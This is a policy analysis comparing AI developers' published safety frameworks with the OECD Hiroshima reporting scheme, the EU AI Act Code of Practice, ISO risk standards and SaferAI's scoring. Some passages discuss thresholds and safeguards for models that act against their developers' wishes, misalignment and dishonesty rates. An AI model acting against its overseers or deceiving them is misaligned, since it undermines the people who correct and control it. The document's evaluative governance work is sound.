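The Hiroshima Process involves reporting as well as signing. The OECD launched the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, at the G7's request, to monitor whether organisations were applying the code of conduct. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a questionnaire that follows the code's eleven actions. Organisations must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

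According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can delist an organisation that has given inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, but it does not look for such cases itself and relies on others to find them.

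By the launch, thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to the OECD (2025), and all of them eventually did. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to report, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a Korean preparatory school. By the end of the year, the first round had grown to 25 reports, including Amazon's.

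The OECD analysed 20 of these in September 2025, in *How are AI developers managing risks?* Its main findings, which the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises, are mostly descriptions of common practice:

- Organisations that develop highly capable models have capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards.
- Larger technology firms tend to concentrate on systemic risks and have more advanced methods of evaluation.
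- Most organisations combine several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, moderating outputs and releasing systems in stages.
- Companies that sell to consumers publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but few have adopted technical tools such as watermarks.
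- Contact with governments and academics is common, and contact with civil society less so.

These findings show which practices exist, at least on paper, but not how far any company falls short of the code. The OECD did not score the reports, which would have been difficult to compare. The OECD's definition of advanced AI covered both the largest developers and small teams that adapt existing models, and participants asked for clearer questions and a shared glossary.

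Participants also "strongly object" to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This concern has some merit, because a company that describes a weakness in detail could score worse than one that gives a vague but reassuring answer, especially if nobody checks the answers. But the objection comes from the organisations that a ranking would expose. Without any comparison, the scheme gives a company with weak practices little reason to improve them.

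Several participants found the reporting exercise useful because it clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Reporting could therefore improve a company's conduct even if nobody outside the company read the report.

### The second round

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire followed in May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified it, added questions on AI agents, and separated the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that build applications or use them. It especially wanted smaller firms to take part. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September in its next analysis.

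The OECD published 35 reports under the new version between 2 October and 19 November 2026, up from 25, but very little of the increase came from developers of the most capable models. Sixteen of the 35 organisations had reported before, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 19 newcomers, only Cohere has published a safety framework. Ten of the newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

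Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had no new report on the list at the end of November, although more than twelve months had passed since their last one. Amazon was one of the nine. It was also one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version. Only about twenty of those had a report on the list six months later. More may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

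Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and all Chinese companies are absent from both rounds. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' absence to their being based outside the G7. That cannot be the whole explanation, because organisations from South Korea, India, Israel and Romania, which are also outside the G7, have reported. But the scheme is open only to certain jurisdictions, and if China is not one of them, the absence of DeepSeek or Alibaba does not show whether they would be willing to report.

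### Mistral: signatures without a published framework

Mistral made the Seoul commitments, signed the EU Code and pledged in May 2026 to report to the OECD. But it had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it that summer, and the OECD's list had no report from it at the end of November.

In November 2026 it signed another pledge, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée presents as a statement of "common responsibility" for building safe and widely available AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call has no means of enforcement.

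The Seoul commitments required Mistral to publish a framework, and it missed the deadline by more than a year. It has not necessarily broken the EU Code, because the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk and does not oblige a company to publish its full framework. Mistral could have an unpublished full framework, or it could have had no model that required one.

The second possibility is becoming less likely as Mistral's models grow. On 6 October 2026 the company launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, its most capable model, which uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six computing operations per active parameter for each token. By that estimate, the model would pass the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, after about 34 trillion tokens. If Mistral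 trained it on more than that, the company, as a signatory, is committed to having a framework.

### Chinese developers and national rules

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never made the Seoul commitments, and neither has taken a public position on the EU Code. They score zero in every count above. These scores may understate what they do, because a company without a framework can still be subject to national rules.

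China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. American developers had no comparable national duty at the time. The Future of Life Institute briefed its graders on Chinese laws, standards and policy guidance to help them take such differences into account. The institute concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai "largely" reflected this regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

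The three companies have also signed a set of domestic voluntary commitments, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, whose current version dates from July 2025. It includes commitments to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to test systems regularly for security weaknesses. The commitment on baselines resembles the Seoul promise to set thresholds, but the companies have not published frameworks showing which baselines they chose.

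Given these national rules, a missing framework does not prove that a company does nothing about safety. The rules are weaker evidence that the company manages the risks that frameworks cover, because the 2023 measures mainly concern unlawful or politically sensitive content, and the Chinese document that addresses loss of control and AI-assisted weapons is only guidance. Neither DeepSeek's published documents nor these rules specify the point at which the company would hold back a dangerous model.

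## Side-by-side comparison of company texts with the EU Code

Counting can establish that a company has a framework, but checking whether the framework contains what the EU asked for means comparing each provision of the EU Code with the company passages on the same subject. This is the most direct test of the claim that companies fall short, because the standard is an official text rather than a checklist the researcher designed. The comparison is difficult because two passages on the same subject can require very different things.

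### The 2025 mapping

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, with all the safety commitments in the Code's third draft (II.1 to II.16). Under each measure, they listed the excerpts that seemed relevant. They gave no scores, although Stelling also led the separate study that scored frameworks on 65 criteria. They cautioned that the mapping does not indicate legal compliance.

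In the comparison, at least five companies had relevant passages for most of the Code's measures, but five is well under half of the companies reviewed. The remaining measures had relevant passages from fewer than five companies, possibly none.

METR's survey of common elements prints company wording next to the final Code. Its counts suggest that company precedents are plentiful for safeguards, oversight and updates, and scarcer for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. They are scarcest for harmful manipulation. Only two of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, list manipulation or persuasion among the risks they cover.

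The mapping also includes system cards, which makes it broader than a study of frameworks alone but harder to interpret. A system card may report that outsiders tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. That is a precedent for outside testing, but unlike the Code, it doesn't commit the company to using outsiders for the next model.

The mapping used the third draft of the Code and was already out of date when it appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code. The European Commission had described the third draft as containing sixteen safety and security commitments, and the final version has ten, so a finding about a numbered measure in the draft does not carry over to the measure with the same number in the final text.

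METR's templates for a framework that follows the Code give some idea of what changed between the third draft and the final version. The template for the third draft began with known unacceptable risks and dealt separately with how to discover and assess others. In the template for the final Code, all risks go through one sequence of identification, analysis and a decision on acceptability. The same four main risks appear in both, so company passages about them should still be relevant, but passages about procedure need a fresh comparison.

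### One measure in full: acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) sets out the rules on risk tiers and the safety margin. For each of the four specified risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier not yet reached, and justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The company may take account of the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and of risk estimates, but only in addition to its capabilities.

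In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 4.1 of the Code, in an indicator sheet for its AI Safety Index. The entries are a useful record of what the companies had written, but the sheet makes the Code sound stricter than it is. According to the sheet, the measure requires "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", whereas the Code lets a company define a tier by what a model can do, without stating how much risk that ability creates. The sheet also checks for "key risk indicators" and "key control indicators", which are terms from general risk management and do not appear in the measure. Some of the shortfalls it records therefore concern things the Code does not require.

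#### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Only the highest threshold for AI research included a number. The institute quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and notes that the company shared a more specific list of dangerous capabilities only with selected organisations. The public text set out tiers but did not provide a way to measure most of them or explain why they were set at the right level.

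Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was still current in early December 2026. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The last is now fairly concrete. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. The others still depend on phrases such as "significantly help", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Misalignment and automated research have only one threshold each, so if a model reached either threshold, Anthropic would lack the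 unreached tier that the Code requires for that risk.

A bigger difference from the Code is what happens at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Under version 3.4, Anthropic explains in regular risk reports whether it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The Code's Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. The two tests would give opposite answers if a company judged a model's risk too high by its own tiers but outweighed by the benefits. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that differ from its policy.

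#### OpenAI

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two tiers for each of its three risk categories. A model at the "High" tier needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" tier also needs them during development. This satisfies, at least in outline, the requirement to describe how the tiers will be used. The institute found no explanation of how OpenAI chose the tiers and no clear link between most of them and particular tests. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no figure for what is sufficient.

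A further gap opened in September 2026 without any change in the text. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Critical is the top tier, so OpenAI's models have now reached every tier for cyberattacks in the 2025 framework. The Code would require a new one, in this framework or in another document. OpenAI may already be working on it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to this threshold.

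#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind came closest to the Code's list of risks. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Its threshold for weapons unusually refers to harm as well as ability. A model reaches it by giving certain actors help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, which is how risk managers normally think about risk. But the framework does not put a number on "severe", so a reader cannot calculate the expected harm.

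The institute found that Google DeepMind attributes its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. The threshold for manipulation and the two levels for misalignment were exploratory, and the company was still working out what safeguards the higher misalignment level would need. The Code asks for at least a high-level description of the safeguards at every tier.

#### Meta

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, has the clearest link between risk tiers and decisions. Meta releases a model at "moderate" risk, withholds it at "high" risk, and stops development at "critical" risk unless it can mitigate the risk. The definition of critical risk is weak because it requires that the model "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, if two companies' models could each guide the same attack, neither would count as critical, though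 each would be just as dangerous as if the other did not exist.

The institute also noted that Meta did not pair its thresholds with specific safeguards, and that it withheld details of how an attacker might carry out each scenario, citing security. The second omission is easier to defend, since those details could help an attacker. The 2025 framework had no tiers for loss of control or manipulation, but the 2026 version covers loss of control. Meta has not signed the Code, so these differences do not breach any commitment to follow it.

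#### xAI

xAI was the only one of the five to set numerical limits on test results, which makes its framework the most measurable. Under its August 2025 framework, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark.

These numbers are the wrong measure for the Code's purposes because they track how a model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses a question or tells a lie, and Measure 4.1 allows propensities only as an addition to capabilities. A model that knew exactly how to make a nerve agent could pass the first test by usually declining to explain. The limit is also loose. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who asked a forbidden question in twenty different ways would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The institute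 adds that xAI did not tie the numbers to any threat scenario or specify which safeguards they would trigger. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

#### Coverage of the four specified risks

The table shows where the five frameworks had a threshold of any kind.

| Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
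|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | None | Misalignment and automated research | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement only | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Automated research; misalignment exploratory | Exploratory |
| Meta, July 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | None | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological | None | Dishonesty rate only | None |

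Even on this generous reading, only Google DeepMind had something in every column. The missing thresholds are the comparison's most reliable finding, because readers can confirm them without judging how strong a passage is. The institute's paraphrase of the Code mentions safety margins, but its entries do not discuss them for any company, so the sheet does not show whether the frameworks included them.

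### A framework written to fit the Code

METR wrote its template from the perspective of an invented developer and released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it. The template partly answers an objection companies might raise, that nobody could write a framework that meets such requirements while the science of evaluation is so young.

Its sample tier for cyberattacks shows what "measurable" could mean. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber abilities. Two testers with the same set of challenges should largely agree on whether a model has reached the tier. They could not be expected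 to agree as closely on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance". The tier can be defined in one short sentence, so difficulty of drafting probably doesn't explain the lack of measurable tiers elsewhere. Companies may prefer qualitative tiers because they want room for judgement. Microsoft gives this reason in its framework, saying that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

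The template also helps establish what belongs in a framework. In the November 2025 version, METR colour-coded the text by whether it derives from the Code's rules on framework contents, from California's SB 53, or from neither. METR interprets the Code as requiring the framework to describe how a company will identify, analyse, decide on and mitigate risks. The Code also requires companies to report incidents and keep records, but on this reading the framework does not have to cover either. A study may therefore be wrong to mark down a framework for having no incident procedure, since the company may document one elsewhere.

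METR warns that the template's safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers and that the document might not fully comply with the Code. It also does not believe that the template is "state-of-the-art" or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that adopted the template unchanged could have a passage for nearly every requirement and still, in METR's opinion, fall short of that commitment. The template also leaves blanks, including one for the company to justify the points at which it tests its models, and only the company can explain why its choices keep those models safe.

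### Comparison with risk management standards

The missing justifications matter more because the EU is not alone in asking for them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the expectation is much older than the EU Code. The memo compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. It also draws on a standard for medical devices. Like the mapping, it describes similarities and differences without scoring them.

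Under the standards, an organisation should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, then judge each risk by those criteria. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly skip this step in their frameworks. They name a capability that should trigger safeguards, but seldom explain how likely or severe harm would be at that point. Anthropic was among the most explicit about where its levels came from. It said it had modelled them loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, which explains their format but not where the lines between them fall.

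As a result, nobody can compare tiers. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic had a level called CBRN-4 for weapons and one called AI R&D-4 for research. Nothing in the frameworks establishes whether tiers like these correspond to the same combination of probability and severity, although the shared number suggests equal danger. Aviation does have a common scale. Its standard for catastrophic failures, whether the cause is an engine or a rudder, is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

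The memo found similar looseness at other stages:

- Standards describe a process for discovering risks, while frameworks mostly start from a fixed list.
- Frameworks rely heavily on testing the model, but often leave unclear how a test result translates into a level of risk.
- The medical device standard lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar device only after a systematic study of the differences. Some AI companies also draw on results from comparable models, without making clear whether they do such a study.

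The company frameworks go further than the standards in some areas. Several frameworks provide for outside stress-testing, which the standards rarely mention, and for quick early tests that trigger deeper ones. Some also have channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards do not explicitly address. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the standards predate general-purpose AI and that the bodies that maintain them revise them only every few years. The aviation figure also rests on decades of flight data, and there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a rate.

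Still, the memo strengthens the case against the frameworks on one point, which is whether they explain why a threshold is where it is. International standards for ordinary industries have long called for such explanations, so an American company could not dismiss this as a European concern, as it reasonably could with harmful manipulation.

### Whether the Code goes far beyond current practice

The mapping seems to conflict with a widely shared view of the Code. CSET (2025) wrote in July 2025 that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices", yet in the same month Stelling and colleagues found precedents from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures.

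Arithmetic partly explains how every requirement can be current practice at some company even though no company meets them all. Suppose a code has ten measures, the industry has twelve companies, and exactly five companies have a passage on each measure. Every measure then has five precedents, but the fifty passages average only about four per company, so the average company covers fewer than half of the measures. The same reasoning lies behind the peer ceiling, the score that a company would get by adopting the best provision from any company's framework on every criterion.

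But this can't be the whole explanation, because precedents are spread unevenly across companies. In METR's survey, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all nine common elements, while Cohere had four. If missing topics were the only cause of the gap, those six would have nearly closed it by December 2025.

The rest of the explanation is how strong the commitments are. METR's survey counts both Meta and xAI as having capability thresholds, and a mapping could quote both under Measure 4.1. But neither would satisfy the measure as written, because Meta's thresholds were not numerical and xAI's numbers did not measure capabilities. CSET's reasons also concern the strength of commitments more than their presence. It cites assessments which found that companies had almost universally failed to define acceptable risk, and that fewer than half of the firms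 in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. A company can have a capability threshold of the kind METR counted without stating how much risk is acceptable.

The two findings are compatible. By 2025 most of the Code's topics were familiar to the industry, and a company that wanted to comply could copy existing examples for many of them. The Code added a requirement to cover all of them together, in measurable form and with reasons. CSET's "far beyond" is fair for a company such as Cohere, whose framework lacks whole topics. For Google DeepMind, it overstates the gap in coverage but not in justification.

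### Documents that outsiders cannot compare

All of these comparisons use public documents, so they omit what companies file with the AI Office, including the "details of the safety margins incorporated" that belong in each model report. According to CSET, the Code calls for a public summary only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. The comparisons may also omit provisions in separate documents for regulators, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

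The possibility of confidential documents affects some findings more than others. If a public framework doesn't mention a safety margin, that is weak evidence that the company has none. The lack of a manipulation threshold in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks is somewhat stronger evidence, since both companies had published their other thresholds and had no obvious reason to hide this one. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, explicitly states its test of risks against benefits. A confidential document could add a stricter test for Europe, but Anthropic would then be applying two standards to the same model.

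## Scoring frameworks against a checklist

The comparisons with the EU Code and with ISO standards identify where company texts fall short, but they do not give each company an overall score. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published such scores for the twelve frameworks as they stood that October. They based the scores on 65 criteria and revised them slightly in 2026. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

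SaferAI derived its criteria mainly from how other high-risk industries manage risk, so these percentages measure a company's distance from that ideal rather than its compliance with international rules.

### Where the criteria come from

Before SaferAI's study, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators, and grades from A to F. Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether a framework would be effective. The others cover feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The paper did not grade any company. SaferAI adopted much of the paper's argument for public grading, including the point that companies care about their reputations, but did not adopt the paper's criteria. In SaferAI's view, a criterion as broad as robustness can reveal a problem without making clear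 what a company should change.

The 65 criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Three of its six authors also worked on the scoring study, so largely the same people wrote the criteria and scored companies against them.

Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. A company first identifies its risks, including ones that nobody has yet named, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm. It then sets a risk tolerance and turns it into pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model has become, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. For the invented company with the novice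 trial, the risk indicator is how much more often novices succeed with the model than without it, and the control indicator is the share of misuse attempts that the filters stop. In treatment, the company puts the safeguards in place and keeps checking that they meet their threshold. Governance covers who makes these decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that everyone has followed the rules.

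The parts depend on each other. The invented company could work out that its filters must fail at most once in 2,000 attempts only because it had stated a tolerance and estimated how misuse would lead to deaths. Without a stated tolerance, a company can still have filters and committees, but it cannot show that they are good enough.

### How a framework gets its score

Stelling and colleagues counted only what appears in the frameworks. They left out research papers and system cards, partly because large companies publish more of them and partly because a system card records a single occasion. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 marks.

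Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the matter, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for a partial treatment with few details, and 50 for a structured approach with important gaps. A full mark on the internal audit criterion, for example, requires an independent body inside the company with the power to review both risks and safeguards.

| Mark | Company | What the framework provides |
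|---|---|---|
| 50% | Microsoft | The company's existing governance procedures apply, including independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether auditors would examine AI risks or only procedures |
| 25% | G42 | Independent internal audits, which only verify compliance with the framework |
| 25% | Anthropic | Internal compliance reviews and some independent validation, but no named audit function |
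| 10% | Google DeepMind | A governance review, with no named body or scope |
| 10% | xAI | Regular reviews of its own adherence, which are not independent |
| 0% | The other seven | Nothing relevant |

The difference between 0 and 50 seems fair. But another scorer could reasonably have reversed the order of Microsoft and G42, because G42 promises audits of this framework specifically, while Microsoft refers to its existing company-wide procedures.

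Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Only OpenAI and G42 describe a process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse. Both scored just 25 percent because each company can choose whether to use the process. Pause commitments also score lower when they use phrases such as "may consider."

One researcher gave the initial marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two other researchers then reviewed the marks and the reasons for them, and the group made changes until little disagreement remained.

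The marks then go into a series of weighted averages. Anthropic's governance score, for example, combines decision-making (44 percent), advice and challenge (39), audit (50), oversight (50), culture (63) and transparency (72):

0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 39 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 = 48.7

This rounds to 49 percent. The four parts count equally towards the total, so Anthropic's overall score is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49, or 34 percent. Internal audit makes up half of the audit score, audit makes up a fifth of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so internal audit carries 2.5 percent of the overall score. Anthropic would therefore gain only about 0.6 points by matching Microsoft's mark for internal audit.

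### The results

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
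| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest, and no company reaches 50 percent in any part. Expert panels have ranked some of the other companies differently.

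The scores support the earlier finding that companies differ more in the strength of their commitments than in the topics they cover. Six companies had all nine common elements METR counted, but their total scores here range from 18 percent for Microsoft to 34 percent for Anthropic. Google DeepMind covers more of the EU Code's four specified risks than any of its main competitors, yet it ranks fifth. Its governance score is particularly low because its framework refers to "appropriate" governance bodies without naming them.

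Companies scored well on some criteria. Ten of the twelve received at least 50 percent for their rules on who decides whether a model goes ahead, and on what basis. Amazon scored 74 percent for its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. Anthropic received full marks for stating how often it would test its models, by time elapsed and by growth in computing power.

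### The weakest points

**Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. Amazon, for instance, received 10 percent for noting that its expert testers bring "early insights" into emerging capabilities, which falls short of a commitment to search for new dangers before each release. Ziosi and colleagues found the same weakness. The gap is serious if new models develop abilities that their makers did not expect, but companies could narrow it fairly easily because published methods of open-ended testing already exist.

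**Risk tolerance.** No company says how likely a harm of a given size would have to be to become unacceptable, so all twelve scored zero on the criterion that requires both a severity and a probability for every risk. Two companies quantify severity but not probability. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta has the highest overall score for risk tolerance, 22 percent, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk.

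The frameworks are just as vague about safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10 percent for numerical targets, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may succeed. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below its tolerance, which would be hard to do without first stating that tolerance.

**Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' wishes was 6 percent, the lowest of any kind of safeguard. OpenAI scored highest, at 30 percent. It lists properties that would make such a model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but doesn't explain how it would show that a model has them. Google DeepMind says it is researching the problem. Anthropic promises to make an affirmative case for safety without explaining how it would build one.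 Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, since nobody knows how to reliably control much more capable models. Still, a framework could specify the capability level at which the company must have an answer, and few do.

**Independent oversight.** Only Anthropic clearly designates an executive to oversee its framework, and it is unclear whether that person makes the risky decisions or checks them. Only OpenAI and Naver have strong provisions for a board committee. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promises roughly yearly reviews limited to procedure. All twelve companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators can write up their findings without interference.

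Some of these zeros may reflect what a company wrote more than what it does. A large company with an established audit department may not have mentioned the department in its AI framework, or may not have extended the department's work to AI. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and the framework alone does not show which is true.

### The peer ceiling

To calculate the peer ceiling, Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark any company received on each criterion and combined those marks with the usual weights. In governance, the resulting imaginary company would have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, Anthropic's responsible executive and outside trust, Microsoft's named risk owners and NVIDIA's safety drills. It would score 75 percent, compared with 49 percent for Anthropic. Across all four parts, it would score 54 percent.

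This makes it possible to split each company's shortfall into two parts. Anthropic is 66 points short of a perfect score. It could gain 20 of those points by copying provisions from other frameworks, while the remaining 46 would require stronger text than any company had written. For a company at the median, copying would add 36 points and triple its score.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the shortfall have different causes. Governance has the highest ceiling and the largest distance between ceiling and median, 55 points. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so the problem there is mostly that AI companies have not adopted existing practices. Analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, at 39 percent, and its median is only 22 points lower. In this area, better methods may not exist yet for companies to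 copy.

That explanation is plausible but slightly too simple. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes through the stages of risk management in similar terms and describes unsolved problems under each heading, so more than one part needs new methods. Some of the missing analysis also needs no new science. A company could state the highest probability of a mass-casualty attack it would accept, even if it couldn't measure the actual probability precisely. It couldn't yet do a good job of proving that it stays below that figure.

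The ceiling is also probably somewhat too high, because it takes the highest of twelve uncertain marks on each criterion and so picks up cases where the scorers were too generous. Some of the best provisions may also be easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models face less pressure to do what they have written. The ceiling is therefore good evidence that some company was willing to publish each provision, but much weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of them.

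### The checklist and the EU Code

SaferAI's checklist and the EU Code have a good deal in common, which may be why people confuse them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) places the heading "Classification of Applicable Known Risks", which is also the title of a group of SaferAI's criteria, beside the Code's Measure 2.1. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) likewise places decision-making, another of SaferAI's groups, beside the Code's rules on when a company may proceed and who is responsible. A reader of these sheets could easily conclude that SaferAI had scored companies against the Code.

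Stelling and colleagues do not make that claim. They call their checklist aspirational and say only that it resembles parts of the Code. A company could comply fully with the Code and still score far below 100 percent. For example, two of the criteria, which together account for nearly 5 percent of the total score, require a risk tolerance with probabilities, which the Code does not. None of the 65 criteria covers the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents, so a company with a perfect score could still break the Code by reporting a death three weeks late.

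For the question of international expectations, individual criteria are more useful than totals. The commitment to stop if safeguards fail is a good example because the companies accepted it in Seoul. No company scored above 50 percent on it. Four reached that mark, each with a different weakness:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" tier, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
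- Anthropic promised to pause training, but used weaker language about models it had already released.
- Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe.
- xAI said that it "may" shut a system down.

The other eight scored 25 percent or less. This is direct evidence that their written frameworks fall short of an expectation the companies themselves endorsed. The scores on outside testing can be used the same way, since all three international texts encourage it. Anthropic scored 50 percent for letting outsiders repeat its evaluations, and no other company scored above 25 percent.

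### Objections to the scores

The most obvious objection to these scores is that they measure only what a company has written. xAI scored zero for security measures because its framework states little more than that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon scored 74 percent for its three pages of detail, but xAI's actual security could be better or worse than Amazon's. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies have little reason to hide plans that are not sensitive, and that a safety team that cannot get commitments into a public document may also lack influence over decisions.

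The first reply is stronger for governance than for security, because a full account of a company's defences might help an attacker, while the names of its risk committee members would not. The second is reasonable speculation, but the study doesn't test it. Neither reply accounts for the legal risk of making a firm promise under California's SB 53, which could lead a careful company to promise less than it actually does.

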